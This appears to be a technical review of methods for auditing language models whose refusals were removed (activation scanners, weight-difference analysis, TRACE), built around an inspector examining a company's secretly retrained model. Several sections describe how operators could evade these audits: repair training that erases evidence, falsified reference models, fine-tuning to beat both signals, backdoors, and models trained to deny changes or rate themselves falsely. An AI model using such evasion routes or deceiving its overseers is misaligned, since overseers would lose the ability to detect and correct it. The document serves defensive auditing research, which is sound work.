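Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner that checks for changes to a model's safety training rather than for a malicious character. It runs pairs of similar prompts through the model, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse. It uses 16 pairs for each of three subjects: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse.

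For each subject, the scanner subtracts the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones. This gives a direction, and the scanner measures how far each prompt's activation lies along it, a number called its projection. It then calculates:

separation = (mean projection of harmful prompts − mean projection of harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much projections vary within each group. If harmful prompts average 6 and harmless ones average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 4. If retraining lowers the harmful average to 4, the separation falls to 2.

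The scanner tries several middle layers and uses the one with the greatest separation. A score above 3.5 passes, a score from 2 to 3.5 produces a warning, and a score below 2 counts as critical. This first check requires no reference model. The whole scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model.

Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models: seven ordinary assistants, two base models without assistant training, two abliterated models and three models advertised as uncensored. To see how well the thresholds generalise, Messenger left out each model in turn, recalculated them from the other 13 and then classified the model left out. The scanner put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the expected category.

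Two of the scanner's four errors are less serious than they sound. In one, it flagged the Mistral model that was labeled ordinary but rarely refused, so the flag was reasonable. In another, it rated an abliterated Llama model critical, while Messenger's labels put that model at warning. In the other two, the scanner passed models that complied with nearly everything.

However, the 71% figure overstates how well refusal removal was detected. The base models had no safety training to remove, and Messenger describes the two Dolphin models among the uncensored ones as trained from scratch on data without refusals. That leaves three finished assistants whose refusals were removed, and the first check flagged only one of them.

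The individual scores are also uncertain because each depends on only 16 pairs. When Messenger recalculated them on random resamples of the pairs, the typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 units wide, almost as large as the passing score of 3.5. Four of the six ordinary models that passed had intervals that extended below that score. Models with greater separation on harmful content tended to comply with harmful requests less often (a correlation of −0.55), but the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant when Messenger compared only the models' rankings.

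### Four kinds of modification

The scanner has a second check for auditors who have a reference model. It compares the two models' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or its separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger uses the results of both checks to distinguish four kinds of modification.

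| Modification | Example | Separation on harmful content | Similarity to the reference direction | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent | Base models and two Dolphin models | 0.5 to 1.4 | 0.38 for one Dolphin model | 75% to 95% |
| Abliteration that weakens the separation and rotates the direction | Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 3.3 | As low as 0.30 | 93% |
| Abliteration that only rotates the direction | Gemma-2-9B, abliterated | 4.5 | 0.84 on average, 0.70 at lowest | 100% |
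| Fine-tuning that leaves both intact | DarkIdol, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | Described as preserved | 97% |

The two abliterated models differ because their makers used different procedures. The maker of the Gemma version reported that the standard weight edit did not work properly on that model's architecture, and used a modified one. An auditor therefore can't tell from a label such as "abliterated" what trace to expect.

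Messenger counts the abliterated Gemma as caught by the second check, but the case is marginal. The model's similarity fell below 0.8 at some layers, but at the layer the scanner would normally use, it was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model would have passed both checks. Running the first check on every layer would not have helped, because the abliterated model's separation closely followed the ordinary Gemma's throughout.

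It is also unclear how often the second check would flag an innocent company. The table of comparisons includes only one unmodified model, which Messenger compared with itself. In a separate test, storing a model at lower precision changed its separation by at most 4.4%, but Messenger did not report how far harmless fine-tuning rotates the directions. Another audit, *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), combines an activation score with a comparison of the weights.

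### A model whose activations looked intact

DarkIdol is a publicly available fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B that its makers advertise as uncensored. It passed the first check with a separation of 5.45, close to the original Llama's 5.67. Messenger measured the separation at layers from 20% to 90% of the way through the model, and it never fell below 4. Messenger also describes DarkIdol's direction as preserved, but omits the similarity score given for the other examples.

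Yet DarkIdol complied with 97% of the harmful prompts in a test of only 20. Messenger also gives the result as 19 out of 20, which is consistent with 97% if a partly compliant answer counted as half. The original Llama had complied with 57% of the same prompts, so its refusals were already weak in this test before fine-tuning removed them.

The scanner probably missed DarkIdol because its prompts measure whether a model distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones, not whether it refuses to answer them. A model that recognises a question about explosives as dangerous will process it differently from a question about birdhouses, even if it answers both. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which would explain how this difference could survive the loss of refusals.

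In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) artificially produced a similar state in Qwen2.5-7B and in Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which DarkIdol derives. They added a direction for a "compliant" character to the activations, and refusals became much rarer. Adding the refusal direction back at an early layer did not restore refusals, while adding it at late layers restored some. They concluded that the model still computes a refusal signal, but the compliant character keeps that signal from affecting the answer. Many of the steered answers were incoherent, so this is only a rough analogy for a usable model such as DarkIdol.

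Nobody has established how DarkIdol's makers removed its refusals. Messenger suggests they may have trained the model to prefer compliant answers, changed only its final layers, or trained it so heavily to follow instructions that it suppresses refusals as it writes. If the change is in the final layers, a scanner that also read those layers might detect it. Messenger advises testing the behaviour of every model that passes the scan, and twenty harmful requests were enough to expose DarkIdol.

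### A bad character or a missing safeguard

Suppose the chemical company's engineers trained their model on examples in which a manager openly asks for false inspection records and gets them. The model may have learned only to obey. A persona monitor would then correctly find no malicious character, but the inspector would learn nothing about the missing refusals. The same monitor might flag the model from the company with the faulty repair manuals, even though that model still refused everything it should.

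Zhong and Li found that the direction for a compliant character was nearly unrelated to both the refusal direction and the direction for the default assistant. A model could therefore stop refusing because a compliant character had grown stronger, while a monitor designed to detect villainous characters registered little change.

A refusal monitor addresses the inspector's question more directly, but Messenger's version measures whether the model recognises harm. Its prompts about explosives and malware also reveal little about inspection records. Messenger notes that users can add subjects by writing more pairs of prompts. One could pair an order to record an inspection that took place with an order to record one that did not. A monitor built from such pairs would still miss a model that recognises the fraud and commits it anyway.

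Vetter and colleagues identified refusal features that weakened in models trained on bad advice. These features might make a better target because they respond to refusals themselves. They would need testing on models with and without working refusals, since models trained on insecure code typically still refuse harmful requests.

### Persona monitors and models that lost only their refusals

No one appears to have published a test of a persona monitor on models that lost only their refusals. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o was an ideal candidate, but OpenAI's procedure measures how features change during fine-tuning. The results therefore show how further training changed that model and don't establish whether the toxic persona was already stronger in it than in the ordinary GPT-4o.

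One OpenAI result suggests that the toxic persona feature could miss some of the helpful-only model's bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though this kind of training had sharply raised the helpful-only model's misalignment score.

Nghiem and colleagues came closer to testing this. One of their calibration sets mixes ordinary requests with a small share of harmful ones that the assistant fulfils, but they used this set to build their monitor and did not test the monitor on it. They also left refusals out of the scoring and defined a dangerous model by its rate of malicious answers, so a model that had stopped refusing without becoming malicious would have counted as safe. The harmlessness direction might well respond to lost refusals, because the instructions used to find it were partly about refusing,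 but the monitor uses it to predict malicious answers.

Their results also hint that removing refusals could make some models malicious. For Mistral, training on this set and on insecure code produced substantial data above the 6% line. The Mistral result differs from what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and would strengthen the case for persona monitors if it held for the refusal data alone and in other models.

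Another reason persona monitors might catch some removals is that several of the features that drive misalignment respond to jailbreaks in which a user tells the assistant to play a character without rules. OpenAI's toxic persona feature distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. If training a model to comply with harmful requests strengthens its representation of such a character, the monitor should respond. This argument applies much less to abliteration, which usually involves no training examples.

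A direct test would not require training anything new. Public autoencoders are available for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, and Messenger scanned abliterated versions of both. DarkIdol also derives from Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could measure the persona features in these three modified models and compare them with the originals.

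## Detection by comparing weights with the original, tested on public models

An inspector who has the weights of both the suspect model and the reference model can subtract one from the other without using prompts. The differences are all zero if nobody changed the model, and otherwise their pattern may indicate what kind of change someone made.

### What a weight difference looks like

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but this example uses two of each. Suppose a tiny model's refusal direction is (1, 2), and somebody abliterates the model.

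| | Reference model | Suspect model | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Second row | 1, 4 | −1, 0 | 2, 4 |

The columns of the weight difference are (1, 2) and (2, 4), both multiples of the refusal direction. This is no coincidence, because abliteration subtracts from each column the part that lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest alone. If W is the original matrix and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the difference is:

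ΔW = r (rᵀW)

Every column of ΔW is therefore a multiple of r, however large the matrix.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, splits any matrix into one-direction pieces like this one and ranks them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is a pattern in the input, u is the direction in which the output changes when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of the change. In the example, σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 0. The weight change shifts the output by (5, 10) for an input of (1, 2) and has no effect on the output for an input of (2, −1).

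The energy of the difference is the sum of its squared singular values. The first direction's share is σ₁² divided by that sum, which is 25/25, or 100%, in the example. A difference with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3) has singular values of 5 and 5, so the first direction's share is 25/50, or 50%.

Fine-tuning usually spreads its changes over more directions than abliteration does, because each training example pushes the weights a slightly different way. However, many people fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices that limit the changes to a few directions, often eight. A weight difference concentrated in a few directions therefore doesn't prove that someone abliterated the model.

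### Finding new behaviour without the training data

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the strongest directions to investigate what a model had learned from fine-tuning, without seeing the training data. Its tool, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices through which a layer adds its results to the model's activations, or 40 per layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records how closely the activations line up with each direction. This gives each direction a normal range, and the tool flags any later input whose activations fall outside one of these ranges.

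False alarms become rarer as the tool processes more conversations. If n conversations are of the same kind, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting the record high on a given direction and the same chance of setting the record low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million conversations the chance is at most about 0.26%.

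The researchers tested WeightWatch on backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the tool flagged 93% to 100% of the model's answers to triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. On three models that other teams had trained to forget certain subjects, the tool flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of the answers on those subjects.

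These are detection rates for inputs to models that the researchers already knew were altered, so they don't show how well the tool would distinguish tampered models from untampered ones. A model that has only lost its refusals also has no trigger, so there may be no unusual input to flag.

The researchers also tried a more open-ended audit, which would suit an inspector better. They ran a million conversations through three public assistants, comparing each with its base version. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations. Refusals appeared in the summaries for about 5.5% of the directions in Llama and Qwen, and 1.6% in OLMo. Emoji appeared much more often in Qwen's summaries than in the others. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

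This method can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations. To learn that the chemical company's engineers had trained their model on false inspection records, an inspector would have to include conversations about inspection records, perhaps from the company's own logs.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

A company that retrains its model may also train it to deny the change. The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes an attempt to undo the training to deny. The researchers took the difference between the retrained and original weights, decomposed each matrix, kept only its strongest direction and added the result back to the original model. They hoped that the strongest direction would carry the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones would carry the training to deny it. The 2026 conference abstract *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model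 Diffing* summarises this work.

They applied this to the 56 AuditBench models, giving each truncated model 15 prompts that invited it to confess. An AI agent then made ten guesses from the answers. At least one guess was right 85% to 98% of the time for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time for those trained on example conversations. The document-trained models had confessed far more readily before anyone trained them not to, so removing that training could restore more confessions. Engineers who want a model to falsify records would probably train it on example conversations, so the lower range is more relevant to the chemical company.

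The researchers call their explanation unverified. Their method has trouble with models that learned many things at once. On a model trained to exploit 52 small biases, the strongest direction alone revealed none of them, and keeping two or three directions revealed three biases. The conference abstract adds a second method, which needs only the models' next-word probabilities and performs about as well. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) instead trains add-on weights that make a fine-tuned model describe its own weight difference in words.

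Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning can also concentrate weight changes in one direction, so concentration alone is not reliable evidence of abliteration. The AuditBench researchers plotted weight differences for models that had been fine-tuned with LoRA but not abliterated, and most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, so that direction held at least half the energy in most of the matrices.

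### An audit that combines two signals

Gabriel Hurtado's *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) deals with this problem by adding a measurement of activations. The audit first finds the refusal direction in the reference model's middle layers, using 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The prompts in a pair start with the same verb and cover similar topics, so that the difference between them reflects refusal more than subject matter. The audit then runs prompts of both kinds through each model and calculates:

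gap = (average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts) · refusal direction, averaged over the middle layers

ρ = gap of suspect model / gap of reference model

If the reference model has a gap of 6 and the suspect has a gap of 1.5, ρ is 1.5/6, or 0.25. This ratio stays near 1 when the refusal signal is intact and falls towards 0 when somebody has removed it. Dividing by the reference model's gap makes results comparable between kinds of model, whose activations can differ greatly in size.

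The weight signal is the first direction's share of the energy, averaged over the same type of matrices that WeightWatch uses, again in the middle layers:

E₁ = average of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

A textbook abliteration gives a value of 1. To combine the signals, Hurtado converts each into standard deviations from the average of a group of models, a conversion written as z, and adds them:

score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

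The gap has a minus sign because a low value is suspicious. Suppose the group averages 0.6 on ρ with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.5 on E₁ with a standard deviation of 0.25. A suspect model with a ρ of 0.2 and an E₁ of 0.75 is one standard deviation from the average in the suspicious direction on both measures, so it scores 2.

### Results on 94 public models

Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 public models from four families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, and Qwen models trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model. Testing a model meant downloading it in full and running it on a single workstation, so Hurtado finished testing only 71. An AI classifier judged the models' answers to harmful prompts and labelled 57 of the models uncensored. Hurtado excluded the other 14, which still refused. For comparison, Hurtado tested 37 models that people had modified for reasons unrelated to safety.

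| Signal | AUROC | Detection rate on held-out families | False-positive rate on held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap only | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight concentration only | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |

With a threshold chosen on the same 94 models, the combined score caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 benign ones. Because choosing a threshold this way tends to overstate how well it would work on new models, Hurtado left out each family in turn, set the threshold on the others and tested it on the family left out, which gave the rates in the table. On the same test, Messenger's scanner detected 42% of the uncensored models, even with a reference model, and wrongly flagged 20% of the benign ones.

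The sample is small, with 95% confidence intervals of 81% to 96% for the combined detection rate and 3% to 22% for the false-positive rate. Two of the families share the Qwen design, so holding one of them out is a fairly easy test of how the audit would handle an unfamiliar model.

The labels seem reliable. A second classifier, from a different company, checked the answers of 59 models and agreed with the first on 93% of them. The second classifier checked for harmful answers, while the first checked for refusals. Most disagreements involved models that complied without producing anything harmful.

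### What each signal misses

The activation gap measures refusal along a single direction, so it picks up only part of the change when a tool such as Heretic removes refusals along several directions at once. It also has trouble with reasoning models, because the audit measures activations at the end of the prompt, and in these models the refusal may form later, during the written reasoning. Multi-direction edits and edits to reasoning models still produce a concentrated weight difference, so the combined score detected models that the gap alone had missed. The four models that the combined score missed were ordinary abliterations.

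Hurtado tested the first weakness by removing a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The gap barely moved, with a ρ of about 0.99, while the weight signal reached its maximum. But the edited model still refused every harmful request, so the experiment shows that an edit can leave the gap almost unchanged, not that a successful removal of refusals can. An inspector who relied on the weight signal would have falsely accused someone of removing the model's refusals.

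The weight signal measures how concentrated an edit is, not its purpose. When Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, its refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, but the weight signal stayed at 1.0. On this signal, a company that had strengthened its model's refusals could therefore look like one that had removed them. The activation gap should help clear such a company, but the 37 benign models included none with strengthened refusals, so the measured false-positive rate doesn't cover this case.

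Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found the same ambiguity with a method that translates the strongest directions into words. They built several backdoored versions of the small model Qwen3.5-4B and, for each, a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words from their best version of the method included one related to the hidden behaviour. One backdoor made the model stop refusing when the prompt contained a trigger. The method produced words typical of refusals for this model, but also for its control, which had learned to refuse those prompts. With LoRA training, the refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. With full fine-tuning, they ranked a little higher in the backdoored model.

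Most earlier work on weight differences compared altered models only with their originals. Without the control, an auditor could easily have taken the list of refusal words as proof that someone had removed the refusals.

### Which harmless models the audit flagged

Hurtado's audit wrongly flagged five benign models: three of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes and two of the nine merges. A merge combines the weights of several models, usually in the hope of combining their strengths. The audit flagged neither of the two remaining benign models, which were general instruction-tuned models.

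Hurtado describes the false positives as concentrated in merges, which can make large changes along few directions. The false-positive rate was 22% for merges and 12% for fine-tunes, but there were only nine merges, so one fewer false positive would have lowered their rate to 11%. Merges are plausibly harder to clear, but the data hardly establish it. Merging is common among hobbyists on public sites, so this difficulty, if real, matters more to a site that scans uploads than to a safety inspector.

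An auditor may also use the wrong reference model by mistake. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 assistant with the base model Qwen's developers had started from, so the weight difference included all the assistant training as well as the abliteration. The weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the edit. A deliberately falsified reference defeats the audit, as does retraining designed to evade both signals.

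### Detecting harmful retraining

The chemical company's engineers retrained their model, whereas most of the public models in Hurtado's test were abliterated. Hurtado also checked six full fine-tunes of Qwen models, which are more relevant to the company's case, and found that the weight signal stayed high even as the models became uncensored. This is encouraging, but the signal also responds to harmless edits, so the inspector could conclude from it alone only that somebody had changed the model.

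A method called TRACE is aimed at exactly this kind of retraining. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, start by fine-tuning many copies of the reference model for known purposes. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and others learn ordinary tasks such as maths and coding. The researchers average the weight differences for each purpose and combine the last two averages into a single harmless one. They then look for the mixture that best matches the suspect's weight difference:

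suspect's difference ≈ a × harmful average + b × harmless average

score = a / (a + b), where neither a nor b can be negative

If the best match has a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 0.25. A higher share of harmful training data gives a higher score, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data was harmful. In tests on 760 fine-tunes of four open models, the rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful data was about 0.99.

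TRACE also distinguishes removing refusals from strengthening them. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts, in the same order, and changed only whether the assistant complied with the harmful ones or refused them. TRACE's score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99. A detector adapted from WeightWatch reached only 0.57 on the same pairs, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers applied WeightWatch to different matrices from the ones it was designed for. TRACE worked well even when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, so mixing in harmless examples might not hide the retraining.

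The inspector would have to train the comparison models, though four to eight per purpose were enough in these tests. They would also need to guess roughly what the company had done. When Bao and colleagues tried TRACE on models with a triggered backdoor, its AUROC was 0.23, worse than random guessing. It rose to 0.72 after they added examples of that backdoor to the comparison set. Bao and colleagues tested only models that had learned by imitating example answers, so we don't know how well TRACE would work on models changed by reinforcement learning or abliteration.

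*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) gives a starker example of a detector failing on an unfamiliar method. Paul trained a classifier on features of the weight differences between small Llama models and their originals. Some of the models had gone through preference training with the preferences reversed, so that they learned to favour the harmful or unhelpful answer in each pair. The classifier separated these perfectly from healthy models. But when Paul tested it on models whose weights had been edited by formula, without training, to weaken refusals, it rated every one of them healthier than every preference-trained model, an AUROC of zero.

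Both of Paul's results are less general than they sound. The healthy models had learned by imitating good answers, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect preference training rather than harm. The formula-based edits were so destructive that the models could no longer write coherent text, and nobody would deploy such models. Still, these edits change the weights along roughly one direction, as abliteration does, and a detector calibrated on gradual training had learned to classify that pattern as healthy.

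### From public models to a secret retraining

Hurtado shows that an audit can distinguish openly uncensored models from benignly edited ones in a few well-known families, if it has the right reference model. Platforms that host uploaded models face much the same task, so the results apply to them fairly directly.

These results apply less directly to a company that retrains a model in secret. If the chemical company also fine-tuned its model on its own documents, the weight difference would combine the effects of that training with the change to the model's refusals. Bao and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on 10,000 varied examples. TRACE still ranked the models almost perfectly by their share of harmful data. Hurtado did not run a comparable test of the two-signal audit.

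The company might also remove only the refusals that get in its way. Hurtado's prompts, like Messenger's, reveal little about how a model handles inspection records, so a model that had learned only to falsify them could have a normal activation gap. Excluding the 14 models that still refused made the test cleaner, but it also left out cases where someone had tried to remove the refusals and only partly succeeded.

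Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the models in AuditBench, each explicitly trained to have one behaviour, may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely. The same could be true of public abliterations, whose makers change one thing and have no reason to hide the change.

### Detection without broad misalignment

None of these detectors requires the model to have become malicious. Hurtado's audit checks for a weaker refusal signal and a concentrated edit, while TRACE checks whether the model resembles models trained to comply. Both could catch a model that falsifies records on request, even if that model would pass a test for broad misalignment. A high score on either is therefore not evidence of malice.

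Weight differences may contain traces of broad misalignment too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examined a Qwen model trained on insecure code with LoRA. The weight change was concentrated along a direction for a misaligned character, 3.7 times as much as expected by chance. The effect was weakest after full fine-tuning, so an auditor could not rely on finding it in every model trained on such data.

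*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to build a comparable direction from weights alone. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtract one copy's weight changes from the other's. Adding the result to a model can make it misaligned, and the researchers also used such directions to monitor weights during training. An inspector could measure how far a suspect model's weight difference from the original points in the misaligned direction. This would reveal removed refusals only if removing them pushes the weights the same way, which neither study tested.

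## Tests against operators who hide the change

Unlike people who publish uncensored models, the chemical company's engineers would want the inspector to find nothing, and if they know which tests the inspector uses, they can prepare for them. A test for broad misalignment is of little use against such preparation, because safety researchers have already found that the misalignment is easy to remove.

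### Repair destroys the evidence

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. After 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, all from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, lowered the score to 0.5%. This helps developers who misalign a model by accident, but it also means that a company trying to evade inspection could remove the signature with a fiftieth of the data that produced it.

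The company could remove the misalignment without knowing what had caused it. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each of their misaligned models on good answers from every combination of subject and task. Most of these repairs brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. A company could even erase the evidence unintentionally by fine-tuning the model on good answers for its own work.

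Some of the reported speed of repair may be an artefact of answer length. Rao and colleagues found that 40 good answers about finance seemed to repair a misaligned Qwen model, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. The rapid repair largely disappeared once they controlled for length.

Repair also looks less complete under stricter tests. When Wang and colleagues used a wider set of 179 questions, every kind of bad behaviour became rarer, but some kinds had not returned to their original level by the end of the experiment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) used 320 prompts meant to provoke abuse, stereotyping or harmful advice, and counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each. This makes rare failures much more visible, because a model that answers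 badly 5% of the time will do so at least once in ten attempts on about 40% of prompts.

The tests covered three sizes of GPT-4.1 and scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. The unmodified models averaged 0.07. Training on wrong trivia answers raised the average to 0.71, and repair training on the correct answers lowered it only to 0.43. The largest model recovered best, from 0.80 to 0.18. When trained on insecure code, the smallest model did not recover, scoring 0.21 before repair and 0.23 after.

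Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. The trivia models' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but their behaviour improved much less. An inspector who asked a repaired model about itself could therefore get a falsely reassuring answer, even if nobody had trained it to deny anything.

Many retrained models may have no broad misalignment for an operator to repair. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. Soligo and colleagues had already shown that a model can learn harmful behaviour in one subject without becoming broadly misaligned. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of malicious answers as a sign that nobody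 retrained the model, or that somebody retrained it and hid the change.

### Whether repair also restores refusals

The chemical company needs a model that gives no malicious answers but still writes false inspection records. Repair would help the company only if the refusals did not return, and nobody appears to have tested this directly. Wang and colleagues report misalignment scores after repair but no refusal rates. They also started with models trained on insecure code, which typically still refuse harmful requests, so their experiment could not have answered the question.

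Rao and colleagues ran into the same limitation. Their training changed how their misaligned models answered harmless questions, but had no strong effect on how they responded to a standard set of harmful requests. Since the models had not lost many refusals, we learn little from repairing them about how to restore refusals.

In OpenAI's experiment, the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to undo what the model first learned about it. If refusal removal works similarly, training on harmless data about other subjects might remove the broad misalignment but leave the compliance with harmful requests that the company wants.

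Harmless data can even weaken refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 versions of eight chat models fine-tuned on ordinary data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. General collections of instructions and answers caused most of the weakening, while school maths and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. These models had working refusals before fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show what further training does to a model without them. Still, it gives no reason to expect that training on ordinary good answers would bring refusals back.

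Repair data that includes refusals, though, could teach the model to refuse again. Even then, Mushtaq and colleagues found that extra training data could largely restore refusals in other categories while refusals in the targeted category stayed low. The company also couldn't count on every harmless data set to reduce misalignment, because training on ordinary human-written answers raised the misalignment score of OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o.

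An operator could therefore probably remove the malicious answers and keep the model's compliance with harmful requests, but this is a guess until someone measures both in the same model. The inspector's best response is to send harmful requests directly, because that test would work as well as before if the repair didn't restore the refusals.

### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

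A repaired model may also behave well on standard questions but badly in situations that resemble its original training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and repaired them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. With an added instruction to format their answers like code, they gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction.

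The effect was much larger in models that had learned from insecure code and harmless conversations together. Trained this way, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but up to 25% of the time when the questions included the formatting instruction. At that higher rate, an inspector who knew about the connection with code would need about 11 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. They would need about 730 from the repaired model, even with the right instruction.

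This result can occur without anyone intending it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the security-course data, which had seemed harmless in earlier tests. When they worded questions as material for a class, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models. Egler and colleagues had counted this data set as benign, but their auditing agent's suspicion of it now looks more reasonable.

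Checking the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that examples with little effect on their own can produce hidden, context-dependent misbehaviour when they are part of a larger data set.

The inspector can respond by making the test resemble the company's work. Real work orders, in the company's format and with its standing instructions to the model, are more likely to bring out the behaviour than a published list of questions. They would also show how the model behaves where it could do harm. If the inspector can obtain the training data, the data may show which contexts to try, as they did for the auditing agents.

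### Activation and weight monitors under pressure

Repair can leave traces inside a model. After Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model with health advice, the toxic persona feature was less active but did not return to its original level. A persona monitor might therefore detect a model that passes the behavioural test. But this is a single result, and the repair was not meant to hide anything from a monitor.

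The audit that combines an activation signal with a weight signal has been tested against a more determined opponent. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* reports that an owner with full access trained a small model to evade both signals, in one model family and at one scale. Ordinary fine-tuning did not evade them in the six Qwen fine-tunes that Hurtado checked, so a company that retrains a similar model without trying to defeat the audit is unlikely to evade it by accident.

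The model that passed the audit still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts in a separate test. The sample is small, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 83%. The inspector can therefore check a model that passes the audit by also giving it harmful prompts. For its model to pass both tests, the company would also have to make it refuse the inspector's harmful requests while still obeying the company's.

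Another internal measurement that could help is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Cao and colleagues trained one on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probe read at the end of the user's request separated the two kinds as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A scanner that read only this position would therefore have found nothing wrong.

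The difference appeared at the last position before the answer begins, where models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The more compliant a model had become, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). A probe for the length of the request also deteriorated at this position, though its decline was less closely correlated with the weakening of refusals, so part of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

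An auditor could take both readings. A strong signal at the end of the request and a weak one just before the answer would suggest that the model still recognises harm but has become less likely to refuse. But Cao and colleagues tested only models trained on harmless data by people with nothing to hide, so the measurement hasn't been tested against an operator who knows about it. It also can't show why the refusals weakened.

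### When the operator supplies the original

Most of these measurements compare the suspect model with a reference model, so a company that chooses the reference influences the result. In Hurtado's audit, a suspect with a refusal gap of 1.5 gets a suspicious ratio of 0.25 against a true original with a gap of 6. If the company instead presents a model with a gap of 2 as the original, the same suspect gets a ratio of 0.75 and looks much less suspicious.

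Hurtado tried this with two modified models, using an already abliterated relative as the supposed original. Both passed, with ratios of 0.69 and 0.73. The weight signal also failed, because each modified model and its supposed original had undergone similar edits, so subtracting one from the other removed most of the evidence. In the extreme case, where the company supplies a second copy of the suspect model as the original, the ratio is exactly 1 and every weight difference is zero.

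The same failure affects TRACE, persona monitors that measure changes in features, and side-by-side comparisons of answers, because they all need a trustworthy original too. An honest mistake about which unmodified model to use is less serious, since Hurtado's audit can still detect the edit.

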